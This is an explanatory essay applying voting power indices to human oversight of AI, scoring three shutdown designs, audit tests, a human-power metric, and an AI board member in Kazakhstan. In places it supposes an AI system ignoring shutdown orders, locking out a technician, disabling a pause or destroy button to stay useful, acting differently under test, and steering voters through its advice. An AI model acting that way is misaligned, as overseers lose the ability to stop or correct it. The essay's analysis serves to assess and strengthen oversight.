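The method can also measure the agenda power that Garrett and Tsebelis had in mind. Suppose an agenda setter proposes a level of spending between 0 and 1, and five voters can accept or reject it but not amend it. The proposal needs four votes to pass, and if it fails, spending stays at 0. A voter whose ideal is 0.3 accepts anything up to 0.6, because 0.6 is as close to 0.3 as 0 is. The setter can pass a proposal without the voter who has the lowest ideal, but it must be acceptable to the voter with the second lowest.

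If that second voter's ideal is 0.3 and the setter wants 0.8, the result is 0.6. When the voter's ideal rises a little, the result rises by twice as much, while a small change in the setter's ideal has no effect. If the voter's ideal is 0.5 instead, the setter gets 0.8, and only the setter's ideal affects the result.

Napel and Widgrén draw all six ideal points independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average sensitivity is then 0.625 for the setter and 0.15 for each voter.

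An ordinary power index would leave out much of this difference. If we treat the setter as a player who must consent to any change, the setter has a swing in 6 of 32 coalitions and each voter in 4 of 32. The setter's Banzhaf measure is then only 1.5 times a voter's, but the setter's sensitivity is more than four times a voter's. The simple game records whether spending changes but not who chooses the level. An AI system that drafts plans humans can only accept or reject would be in the setter's position.

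### Getting what one wants

Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt had earlier proposed a *strategic power index*, which also includes preferences. It measures how close the outcome comes, on average, to what a player wants, compared with the result for a dummy. Felsenthal and Machover proved that if the possible outcomes are arranged with perfect symmetry and all positions are random, this index equals the Banzhaf measure times a constant.

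Napel and Widgrén object that in other cases the index measures success. They imagine a group of boys whose leader proposes an activity each afternoon, which the others accept or reject by majority vote. The leader's little brother may come along but has no vote. Because his tastes resemble his brother's, he usually gets an afternoon he likes, and the index ranks him above the boys who vote. Similarly, a human with no say over an AI system could score well if the system happened to do what the human wanted.

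In *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011) defend their preference-based approach, mainly against Braham and Holler, who hold that power is an ability and that a measure of it must therefore leave out what the player wants. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg ask why anybody should care about an ability that it would be irrational to use.

In one of their examples, legislators A, B and C vote in that order on a pay rise for themselves, and a majority decides. Each wants the rise but would rather be seen voting against it. A votes no, knowing that the other two will have to vote yes to get the money. All three have the same power index, but only A gets the rise without voting for it.

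The example shows that the order of voting can be valuable, but A has no more control than the others over whether the rise passes, because any two legislators can pass or defeat it. For human control over AI systems, Braham and Holler's definition is safer, because an emergency may require an ability that nobody has yet had a reason to use.

### Close votes are rarer than coin tosses predict

Under the coin-toss assumption, where every voter tosses a fair coin, the chance that one vote decides an election falls in proportion to 1/√n as the number of voters n grows. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) compared this prediction with data from elections in the United States and Europe. They found that the chance falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, which is much faster.

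The chance that one vote is decisive can be calculated by taking the height of the distribution of one party's vote share at exactly one half and dividing it by n, the number of voters. If every voter chooses by tossing a fair coin, the standard deviation of the vote share is 0.5/√n. In an electorate of a million that is 0.05 percentage points, so the party would get between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent in about 95 elections out of 100. Real electorates of that size are seldom so evenly divided.

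For comparison, suppose vote shares are centred on one half with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, whatever the size of the electorate.

| Number of voters | Chance of a decisive vote with fair coins | Chance with a spread of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 125,000 |

When the electorate grows a hundredfold, the chance falls by a factor of 10 with fair coins and by a factor of 100 with the fixed spread. Gelman and colleagues mention a similar 5-point model as the simplest improvement on coin tosses, though they consider it too limited to describe real elections.

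The result undercuts Banzhaf's finding that the US Electoral College gives voters in large states more power. If states have electoral votes in proportion to their population, that advantage depends on the assumption that people vote as if by coin toss. It disappears if the chance that one vote decides a state with n voters is proportional to 1/n. Gelman and colleagues conclude that proportional weights are basically fair, and that weights based on the square root of the population would disadvantage voters in large places.

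A small board can run the same kind of check on its own records. If the members of the five-seat board voted by tossing fair coins, 20 of the 32 equally likely outcomes would be three-to-two splits, in which each of the three members on the winning side is decisive. The average member would then be decisive in 37.5 per cent of votes. If only 10 per cent of recorded votes were that close, the average member would have been decisive in 6 per cent of them.

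A voting record covers only the proposals that came to a vote. If the AI systems put forward only uncontroversial plans, the humans would rarely be decisive, even though they could still defeat a bad plan.

### Who controls a company

Power indices are hard to test directly because nobody can observe power the way they can observe votes. Leech, in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, chose to study shareholder control because it offered independent evidence. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had studied American corporations in 1932 and found that about 20 per cent of the votes was often enough for working control if the other shares were widely spread. The London Stock Exchange defined a controlling shareholder as one with at least 30 per cent.

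Leech turned this evidence into criteria. The largest shareholder's index should almost always be close to 1 with more than 30 per cent of the votes, often with 20 to 30 per cent, sometimes with 15 to 20 per cent, and virtually never with less. The index should also tend to be lower if the second-largest holding is large.

The data covered 444 large British companies in 1985 or 1986, none with a majority shareholder, and included every holding above 0.25 per cent. Because the smaller holdings were unknown, Leech calculated each index twice, once assuming as few remaining shareholders as possible and once assuming infinitely many. This table shows the number of companies where the largest shareholder's index was at least 0.95. Where the two assumptions give different counts, it shows both.

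| Largest holding | Companies | Shapley–Shubik index at least 0.95 | Normalised Banzhaf index at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | 19 | 2 or 3 | 18 |
| 30–40% | 30 | 0 | 11 or 14 |
| 20–30% | 85 | 0 | 4 or 10 |
| 15–20% | 42 | 0 | 0 or 3 |
| Under 15% | 268 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley–Shubik index also reacted little to the size of the second-largest holding. At Sun Life the largest shareholder had 22.2 per cent and the next had 3.5 per cent, while at Liberty the two largest holdings were almost equal, at 22.6 per cent each. The largest shareholder's Shapley–Shubik index was 0.28 at Sun Life and 0.25 at Liberty. Its normalised Banzhaf index was at least 0.98 at Sun Life but between 0.20 and 0.23 at Liberty. The Banzhaf values are much more plausible if neither of Liberty's two large shareholders could dominate the other.

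Leech rejects the Shapley–Shubik index and finds no reason to reject the Banzhaf index. The comparison clearly favours Banzhaf, but the verdict on Banzhaf alone is generous. The index reached 0.95 in only 29 or 32 of the 49 companies whose largest shareholder had more than 30 per cent, well short of "almost always", though Leech expects exceptions where two or three large shareholders are rivals. The criteria also come from general opinion about how many shares are enough for control, so the test does not compare the scores with observed control in the 444 companies.

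Other tests have had mixed results. Leech mentions William Riker's study of deputies who changed parties in the French National Assembly in 1953 and 1954. Riker found that they had not increased their power as measured by the Shapley–Shubik index. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in supervised online chat rooms, where the participants' main political tool was trading votes. Two standard indices reflected the power of blocks of votes, while other indices and simple proportionality did not. The experimenters had designed the chat rooms to reduce or remove other political forces, so their result suggests that an index can describe the effect of votes alone, but it is weak evidence about committees where friendship, reputation or expertise also matter.

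### Averages and adversaries

Sun Life's largest shareholder had an index close to 1 but could not force a single decision, because the other shareholders held 77.8 per cent of the votes and would win every time if they united against it. The high score comes from the assumption that thousands of small shareholders vote independently. Their votes then nearly cancel out, so 22 per cent is enough to decide the outcome.

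An index averages over what the others might do, whereas a judgment about ability assumes that they do whatever is worst for the coalition. On the five-seat board, H1 has a Banzhaf measure of 0.375 if the other four members toss coins. Suppose an adversary now casts the votes of M1 and M2, while H2 and H3 continue to toss coins:

- **The adversary votes without seeing other votes.** If M1 and M2 both vote yes, H1 is decisive only when H2 and H3 both vote no, so the chance is 0.25. It is also 0.25 if M1 and M2 both vote no.
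- **The adversary sees the votes of H2 and H3 first.** If they agree, M1 and M2 vote the same way as they did. If they disagree, M1 and M2 both vote yes or both vote no. Either way, four members have cast at least three matching votes, and H1's vote never matters.

The rule, the number of votes and H1's a priori score are the same in both cases. The difference is that the adversary deliberately chooses the cases in which H1 has no swing. The three humans together can still force either result, because they can do so however M1 and M2 vote.

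The worst case can be too pessimistic for other purposes. It counts the pair H1 and H2 as powerless, although they get their way whenever any one of the other three members agrees with them. An average is more informative if the others are indifferent or divided. But if an AI system might work against its overseers, the overseers need to be able to win against opposition, however high their average is.

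### An adviser without a vote

Even a correct model of the votes can miss a participant who has no vote. In 1982 Hoede and Bakker introduced an index for groups whose members influence each other. As Rusinowska and de Swart (2007) explain in *On some properties of the Hoede-Bakker index*, the index accounts for both preferences and social structure. Each player starts with an *inclination* towards yes or no. An *influence function* turns these inclinations into the players' actual decisions, which determine the group's decision.

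A player's *Hoede–Bakker index* is based on all the cases in which that player is inclined towards yes, treated as equally likely. It is the share of these cases in which the group decides yes, minus the share in which it decides no.

For example, suppose three humans decide by majority vote after hearing the advice of an AI system, which has no vote. We count the advice as the AI system's inclination. If the humans ignore it, a human inclined towards yes is on the winning side in three cases out of four, so each human has an index of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, which equals their Banzhaf measure. The AI system's index is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, because the group's decision matches its advice half the time by chance.

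Now suppose H3 always follows the AI system's advice. If H1 and H2 agree, their votes decide the outcome. If they disagree, which happens in half of all cases, the AI system decides it through H3's vote. If H2 also follows the advice, the AI system controls two of the three votes and decides every case.

| Humans who always follow | AI system's index from the voting rule alone | AI system's Hoede–Bakker index | Index of each follower | Index of each other human |
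|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 1/2 |
| One | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Two | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |

In the third row, H1 still votes independently but can no longer affect the outcome. An assessor who looked only at the voting rule would give each human a Banzhaf measure of 1/2 in every row.

### Influence on people and influence on results

Grabisch and Rusinowska (2009), in *Measuring influence in command games*, find that the Hoede–Bakker index hides how influence works because it combines everything into one score for the group's decision. They measure influence on each person separately. Their *direct influence index* covers the cases in which a player's inclination differs from the one shared by all members of an influencing coalition. It is the share of these cases in which the player decides as the coalition wants. The cases can be weighted, for instance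 by how likely they are.

An AI system's influence on a person can differ from its influence on the result. Suppose H3 follows the AI system's advice unless both other humans are inclined against it. H1 and H2 can be inclined in four ways, and H3 follows the advice in three of them, so if the four are weighted equally, the AI system's direct influence on H3 is 3/4. The exception doesn't change the group's decision, because when H1 and H2 both oppose the advice, they outvote it whatever H3 does. The AI system still decides half of all cases, as it would if H3 always followed it, so H3's exception is no safeguard on this board.

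Grabisch and Rusinowska also allow for *opposite influence*, where a player reacts against a coalition. If an AI system can predict that a human will always vote against its advice, it could get either vote by recommending the opposite, even though the human may feel independent.

An older approach, by Hu and Shapley, describes formal authority. For each player, it lists the *boss sets*, which are groups the player must obey, and the *approval sets*, which are groups whose consent allows the player to act. These lists define a simple game for each player, called the *command game*. A coalition wins this game if it contains a boss set or consists of the player and an approval set.

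Command games cannot represent every kind of influence. Hu and Shapley's framework implies that all the players together can command each of them. A player who always does the opposite of what the AI system advises breaks this condition, because they vote no even when everyone, themselves included, is inclined to vote yes. Grabisch and Rusinowska show more generally that some influence functions have no compatible command game.

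Hu and Shapley also combine the command games into a long-run distribution of authority. They compute each player's Shapley–Shubik index in every command game, and then find shares of authority that satisfy

π(k) = Σ π(j) × P(j, k)

where π(k) is player k's share, the sum runs over every player j, and P(j, k) is k's index in the command game for j. A player thus has authority by having power over others who have authority.

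The result can make a human look more powerful than they are. Suppose an AI system may act only with a human's approval, but the human always does what the AI system recommends. In the command game for the AI system, both must agree, so each has an index of 1/2. In the command game for the human, the AI system has an index of 1 and the human has 0. The equation then gives the AI system 2/3 of the authority and the human 1/3. Yet the AI system always gets its way, because its recommendation determines whether the human approves. A better calculation would first replace the human's approval with whatever determines it, which leaves the AI system as the only player with power.

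### How much following is enough

Few people follow an adviser every time. Suppose each of the three humans, independently, adopts the AI system's advice with probability r and otherwise votes by tossing a fair coin. The AI system's advice is decisive half the time if exactly one human adopts it, and always if two or three do. Its chance of deciding is therefore

3r(1 − r)²/2 + 3r²(1 − r) + r³ = (3r − r³)/2

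A human's own judgment is decisive if that human does not adopt the advice and the other two votes are split. The other two votes can split only if at least one of those voters does not adopt the advice, and then they split half the time. The chance that the human's judgment is decisive is therefore (1 − r)(1 − r²)/2.

| Probability r of adopting the advice | AI system decides | Each human's own judgment decides |
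|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If each human follows the AI system's advice one time in four, the system already has slightly more influence than any single human, even though it has no vote. This is because its advice reaches all three humans at once.

An assessor cannot read r directly from a record of votes. In this model, humans vote as advised in a share r + (1 − r)/2 of cases, so an agreement rate of 75 per cent would mean that r is 0.5. But, as with suspected blocs, agreement alone does not prove influence. The assessor could ask each human for a provisional vote before showing the advice, then measure what share of those who disagreed with the advice changed their vote. That share estimates the direct influence index, which equals r in this model. Stating a provisional view might make people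 more reluctant to change it, which would make the estimate too low.

Another method is to use test proposals without real consequences and choose at random whether the humans see advice to vote yes or no. The difference in the share of yes votes between the two groups is also an estimate of r. Random assignment keeps the quality of the proposals from distorting the result, though people may take test proposals less seriously than real ones.

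Even if r were close to 1, the effectivity table would not change, because any two humans could still force either result by agreeing on it and ignoring the advice. To use that power, they would have to recognise bad advice, which is difficult if the AI system is also their main source of information about the proposal.

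## Scoring a human–AI shutdown procedure from start to finish

A company wants its three human directors to be able to shut down one of its AI systems by majority vote. It is considering three designs, which differ only in what happens after the vote:

- **Design one.** The switch works by itself as soon as two directors have voted yes.
- **Design two.** The AI system receives the order and must shut itself down.
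- **Design three.** Either the AI system or a human technician can carry out the order.

### From the rules to the scores

The goal is shutdown, and the only other outcome is that the system keeps running. Each director can vote yes or no. In designs two and three, the AI system can carry out an order or ignore it, and in design three the technician has the same choice. Nobody can shut the system down without an order.

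Design two requires the AI system to obey the order, but its list of options still includes ignoring it. Without that option, design two would look exactly like design one.

The next step is to work out which coalitions can force each outcome against the opposition of everyone else.

| Design | Coalitions that can force a shutdown | Coalitions that can keep the system running |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any with two directors | Any with two directors |
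| Two | Any with two directors and the AI system | Any with two directors, or with the AI system |
| Three | Any with two directors and either the AI system or the technician | Any with two directors, or with both the AI system and the technician |

All the humans together can force a shutdown in designs one and three but not in design two, where the AI system alone can keep itself running. In design three, the directors need the technician to force a shutdown, because without the technician they would depend on the AI system.

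The middle column gives a simple game for each design. In design three, the AI system has a swing when at least two directors have joined and the technician has not. That happens in 4 of the 16 coalitions the others can form, so its Banzhaf measure is 1/4. Three of those coalitions have two members and one has three. With five players, the Shapley–Shubik weights for these sizes are 1/30 and 1/20, so the AI system's index is 3/30 + 1/20 = 0.15. The technician has the same role and scores. The directors share the remaining 0.70 equally, so each gets 7/30.

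The AI system is a dummy in design one, but in design two it has a swing whenever at least two directors have joined, which is 4 of 8 coalitions. In a random order of the four players, it is pivotal if it comes third or fourth, so its index is also 1/2.

| Score | Design one | Design two | Design three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik, each director | 1/3 | 1/6 | 7/30 |
| Shapley–Shubik, technician | – | – | 0.15 |
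| Shapley–Shubik, AI system | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Shapley–Shubik, all humans | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Banzhaf measure, AI system | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| AI system's power to prevent a shutdown | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| AI system's power to initiate a shutdown | 0 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

The last two rows are Coleman's measures. The exact 1 for design two means that the AI system has a veto.

The human total does not reliably reveal a veto, although it happens to rank the three designs sensibly. It can rise even when a change makes it harder for the humans to give the order. If design two required all three directors to agree, each of the four players would have an index of 1/4, and the human total would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, although the humans still could not force a shutdown. With nine directors who must all agree, the total would be 0.9, higher than in design three.

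Design three's score depends on how reliably the technician acts. If the technician carries out orders with probability t and the directors vote by tossing fair coins, the AI system decides the outcome with probability (1 − t)/2. This is 1/2 if the technician never acts, as in design two, 1/4 if the technician acts half the time, and 0 if the technician always acts, as in design one. A technician who acts nine times out of ten reduces it to 0.05. That figure assumes that the technician's failures are unrelated to the AI system. If the system could lock the technician out, the failures would happen when carrying out the order mattered most.

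### A form of report

An assessment should begin with what the humans can force, since no total can replace that information. A completed report for design three could look like this:

| Entry | Design three |
|---|---|
| Goal | The AI system shuts down |
| Players | Three directors, one technician, one AI system |
| Rule | At least two directors vote yes, and the technician or the AI system carries out the order |
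| What the humans can force together | A shutdown or continued running. Without the technician, the directors can force only continued running |
| What the AI system can force | Nothing alone. With the technician, continued running |
| Power to prevent a shutdown | Each director 1/2, technician 1/3, AI system 1/3 |
| Power to initiate a shutdown | Each director 3/10, technician 1/5, AI system 1/5 |
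| Banzhaf measure | Each director 3/8, technician 1/4, AI system 1/4 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | Each director 7/30, technician 0.15, AI system 0.15 |
| Other groupings | If the technician always does what the AI system does, the pair can prevent a shutdown and has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2 |
| Assumptions about the rule | No shutdown without an order. The AI system cannot change the votes, disable the switch or block the technician. Nobody else can reach the switch |
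| Assumptions behind the scores | All coalitions equally likely for the Banzhaf measure, all orders equally likely for the Shapley–Shubik index |

The two rows of assumptions are separate because only one affects whether the humans can force a shutdown. If the players don't behave like fair coins, the scores may be misleading, but the humans can still force a shutdown. If the AI system can block the technician, they can't, and design three is really design two. The human total then falls from 0.85 to 0.5, and the AI system's power to prevent rises from 1/3 to 1.

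The form covers only the vote and its execution. If the directors tend to defer to the AI system's advice, the assessor should measure that separately and add it.

### How an audit can find a wrong model

An auditor can test each claim about what a coalition can force. If two directors and the technician can force a shutdown, they will succeed even when the third director votes no and the AI system does everything it can to stop them.

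An ordinary drill, in which everybody cooperates, ends in a shutdown under all three designs, so it cannot show which one is in place. To check for design one, an auditor could disconnect the AI system from the switch and have two directors vote for a shutdown. If the system keeps running, the order was going through the AI system.

Adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one, so it is enough to test the smallest winning coalitions and the largest losing ones. In design three, the six smallest winning coalitions combine two directors with either the technician or the AI system. The four largest losing coalitions are all three directors without the technician or the AI system, and each single director with both. That makes ten tests instead of 32. If one of the losing coalitions causes a shutdown despite the others' opposition, the model omits a route to the switch.

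One failed prediction is enough to show that the model is wrong. The model could still be wrong after ten successful tests, because the opponents may not have found their best move or the AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Auditors should therefore also search access logs for actions outside the listed options and repeat the tests whenever someone changes the AI system's permissions.

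### Measuring power by the goals a person can reach

A power index scores one chosen outcome at a time. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead measure how many different goals a person could reach. They want AI agents to pursue human power as their objective rather than an ordinary reward, so an agent must be able to calculate the measure from its own model of the world, without knowing what any person wants.

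In simplified notation, the power of person h in state s is

W(h, s) = log₂ Σ V(h, s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over every goal g the person might have, where a goal is a set of states, such as those in which the system is off. V is the probability that the person would reach the goal if they had it, given their mistakes and the expected behaviour of everyone else. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable results count for more than uncertain ones.

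A person who can choose between two certain results has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If the person can instead choose between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two different goals, there are four goals the person can reach with probability 1/2 each. With ζ = 2, the squared probabilities sum to 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the person has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

To compare this with the shutdown scores, we can treat all the humans as one rational person with two possible goals, "shutdown" and "keep running", and again set ζ to 2.

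| Design and AI behaviour | Chance of reaching "shutdown" | Chance of reaching "keep running" | Human power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or three, whatever the AI system does | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two, with a binding commitment to obey | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two, obeys without a commitment | 1/2 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Two, never obeys | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The chance of 1/2 in the third row arises because people in Heitzig and Potham's model plan for the worst action that the AI agent has not publicly ruled out. A person who wants a shutdown therefore expects the order to fail, sees no difference between giving it and not giving it, and gives it half the time. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this assumption is not meant to be realistic. It is meant to reward the agent for making binding commitments.

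The effectivity table, by contrast, is the same for all three versions of design two unless the commitment actually removes the AI system's ability to refuse. This is an advantage for a safety assessment, because an AI system might obey every order until it refuses the one that matters. When a system's behaviour is well understood, the metric is more informative about how much people can expect to achieve with it.

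It also covers limits on human attention that a power index ignores. Suppose an agent can offer a person k options, each fulfilling a different goal, and the person is more likely to choose wrongly when there are more of them. The best number is then about

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

where β measures how reliably the person picks the right option. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options.

Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power using a formula that protects those with little. In the simplest case, the agent tries to minimize the sum of 2^(−W) over all people, where W is a person's power in bits. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, the sum exceeds 1 however much power the other gains, so no gain for one person can justify taking away the other's last choice between two options. The full objective also adds up power over time,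 giving less weight to the distant future and penalizing the sacrifice of power at one time to gain more at another.

The first experiment involved one simulated human and one robot in a small grid. A locked door stood between the human and a green square, and only the robot could open it. The robot did not know that the human wanted to reach the square, and learned only from its estimate of the human's power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This proof of concept provides little evidence about shutdown because the environment was tiny and the human and the robot had no conflict.

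Heitzig and Potham's analysis of buttons is more directly relevant to the three designs. They consider an agent that has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. The agent will generally leave only the pause button working, because it could no longer help the human if it were destroyed. It enables the destroy button only if it thinks the human is very unlikely to use it. If it considers itself very helpful, it may even disable the pause button.

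The agent might therefore remove a shutdown power to increase total human power. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase the total. That defence relies on the agent's own estimate of how helpful it is, and they also warn that a faulty world model could lead to wishful thinking. They call for independent testing of the whole approach.

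### Power over the AI industry

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a measure for a different purpose: tracking how power is shifting among groups such as technology companies, academia and civil society. The index would combine several dimensions of power, including its bases, means, scope and degree, into an indicator that policymakers could follow over time.

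The index has no scores yet. The 2025 paper concentrates on the first of the ten steps that a standard handbook recommends for building such an index, a theoretical framework. For the remaining steps, it recommends the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

The proposed index could not distinguish the three shutdown designs, because it deliberately leaves out the power of algorithms themselves and covers the groups that shape them. It also focuses on *episodic* power, which is power that someone exercises, whereas an unused veto is a capacity. Its question about who shapes AI systems still matters for design two. If a supplier can change the AI system's instructions remotely, the supplier holds the veto, and the report should list the supplier as a player.

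### An AI system with a seat on a board

The board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, is a real example to score. In October 2025, the fund announced an AI system called SKAI as an independent board member with voting rights (*First in the Region*, 2025). SKAI had joined the board on 26 September and took part in six of the seven meetings held between then and the end of the year, according to the fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees*.

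SKAI's legal right to vote is in dispute. Article 54 of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, in the English translation on the legal database Adilet, allows only individuals to be directors. Kazakhstan's financial regulator confirmed in a letter to a minority shareholders' association that this rule applies to all joint-stock companies, including those with state ownership. The association concluded that SKAI's appointment was unlawful, according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (January 2026).

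We can nevertheless score the board as the fund describes it. Each director has one vote under the law, and the board decides by simple majority. KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025) records that the government, the fund's sole shareholder, removed one director on 25 September, which left six people on the board. SKAI therefore became the seventh member.

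If all seven attend and vote yes or no, a proposal needs four votes. SKAI's vote can change the outcome only when the six humans split three against three, which happens in 20 of their 64 possible coalitions. Its Banzhaf measure is therefore 20/64, or 0.3125, the same as everyone else's, and its Shapley–Shubik index is 1/7. SKAI can't force or block a decision alone, but the six humans together can do both. Each remaining director has the same score as before the change because SKAI replaced a human who had one vote.

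An eighth member joined on 20 December, and Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists seven people and SKAI at year-end. With eight members, a tie is possible. The law lets a company's charter give the chair, here the prime minister, a casting vote.

| Board, with everyone attending | Votes needed | Chair's Banzhaf measure | SKAI's Banzhaf measure | Humans' Shapley–Shubik total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
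| Six people and SKAI | 4 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.857 |
| Seven people and SKAI, no casting vote | 5 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.875 |
| Seven people and SKAI, chair has a casting vote | 5, or 4 including the chair | 0.547 | 0.234 | 0.893 |

The eighth member attended none of the three remaining meetings of 2025. Because the law requires a majority of those attending, the first row fits that year's votes better than the other two. If SKAI's vote has no legal effect, SKAI is a dummy and the human total is 1.

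The available evidence suggests that SKAI's vote has made little difference. At a government briefing in January 2026, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, Ablaikhan Ospanov, said that SKAI had voted in favour on practically every item, like the other directors (BAQ.KZ, *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*, 2026). On a seven-member board, SKAI has no swing when all the others vote yes. His remark is not a record of individual votes, however, and it covers only proposals that reached the board.

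SKAI may have more influence through its analysis than through its vote. It gives an opinion on each agenda item, and the board also uses AI to process information and prepare recommendations. The fund could test whether this changes decisions by recording the directors' provisional views before they see SKAI's opinion.

It also matters who can determine how SKAI votes. According to BAQ.KZ, SKAI runs on the fund's own servers and uses a model that belongs to Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence. If one of the human directors could set SKAI's vote, the two would form a bloc with a Banzhaf measure of 0.625 on the seven-member board, while each of the other five directors would have 0.25. This case is hypothetical, but an assessment should include it unless the fund can show that no director can change SKAI's instructions.

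SKAI's vote gives it no control over its own seat. The government decides who sits on the board and can remove a director early, as it did the day before SKAI joined. In the game with the goal "SKAI leaves the board", the government therefore wins alone and SKAI is a dummy.
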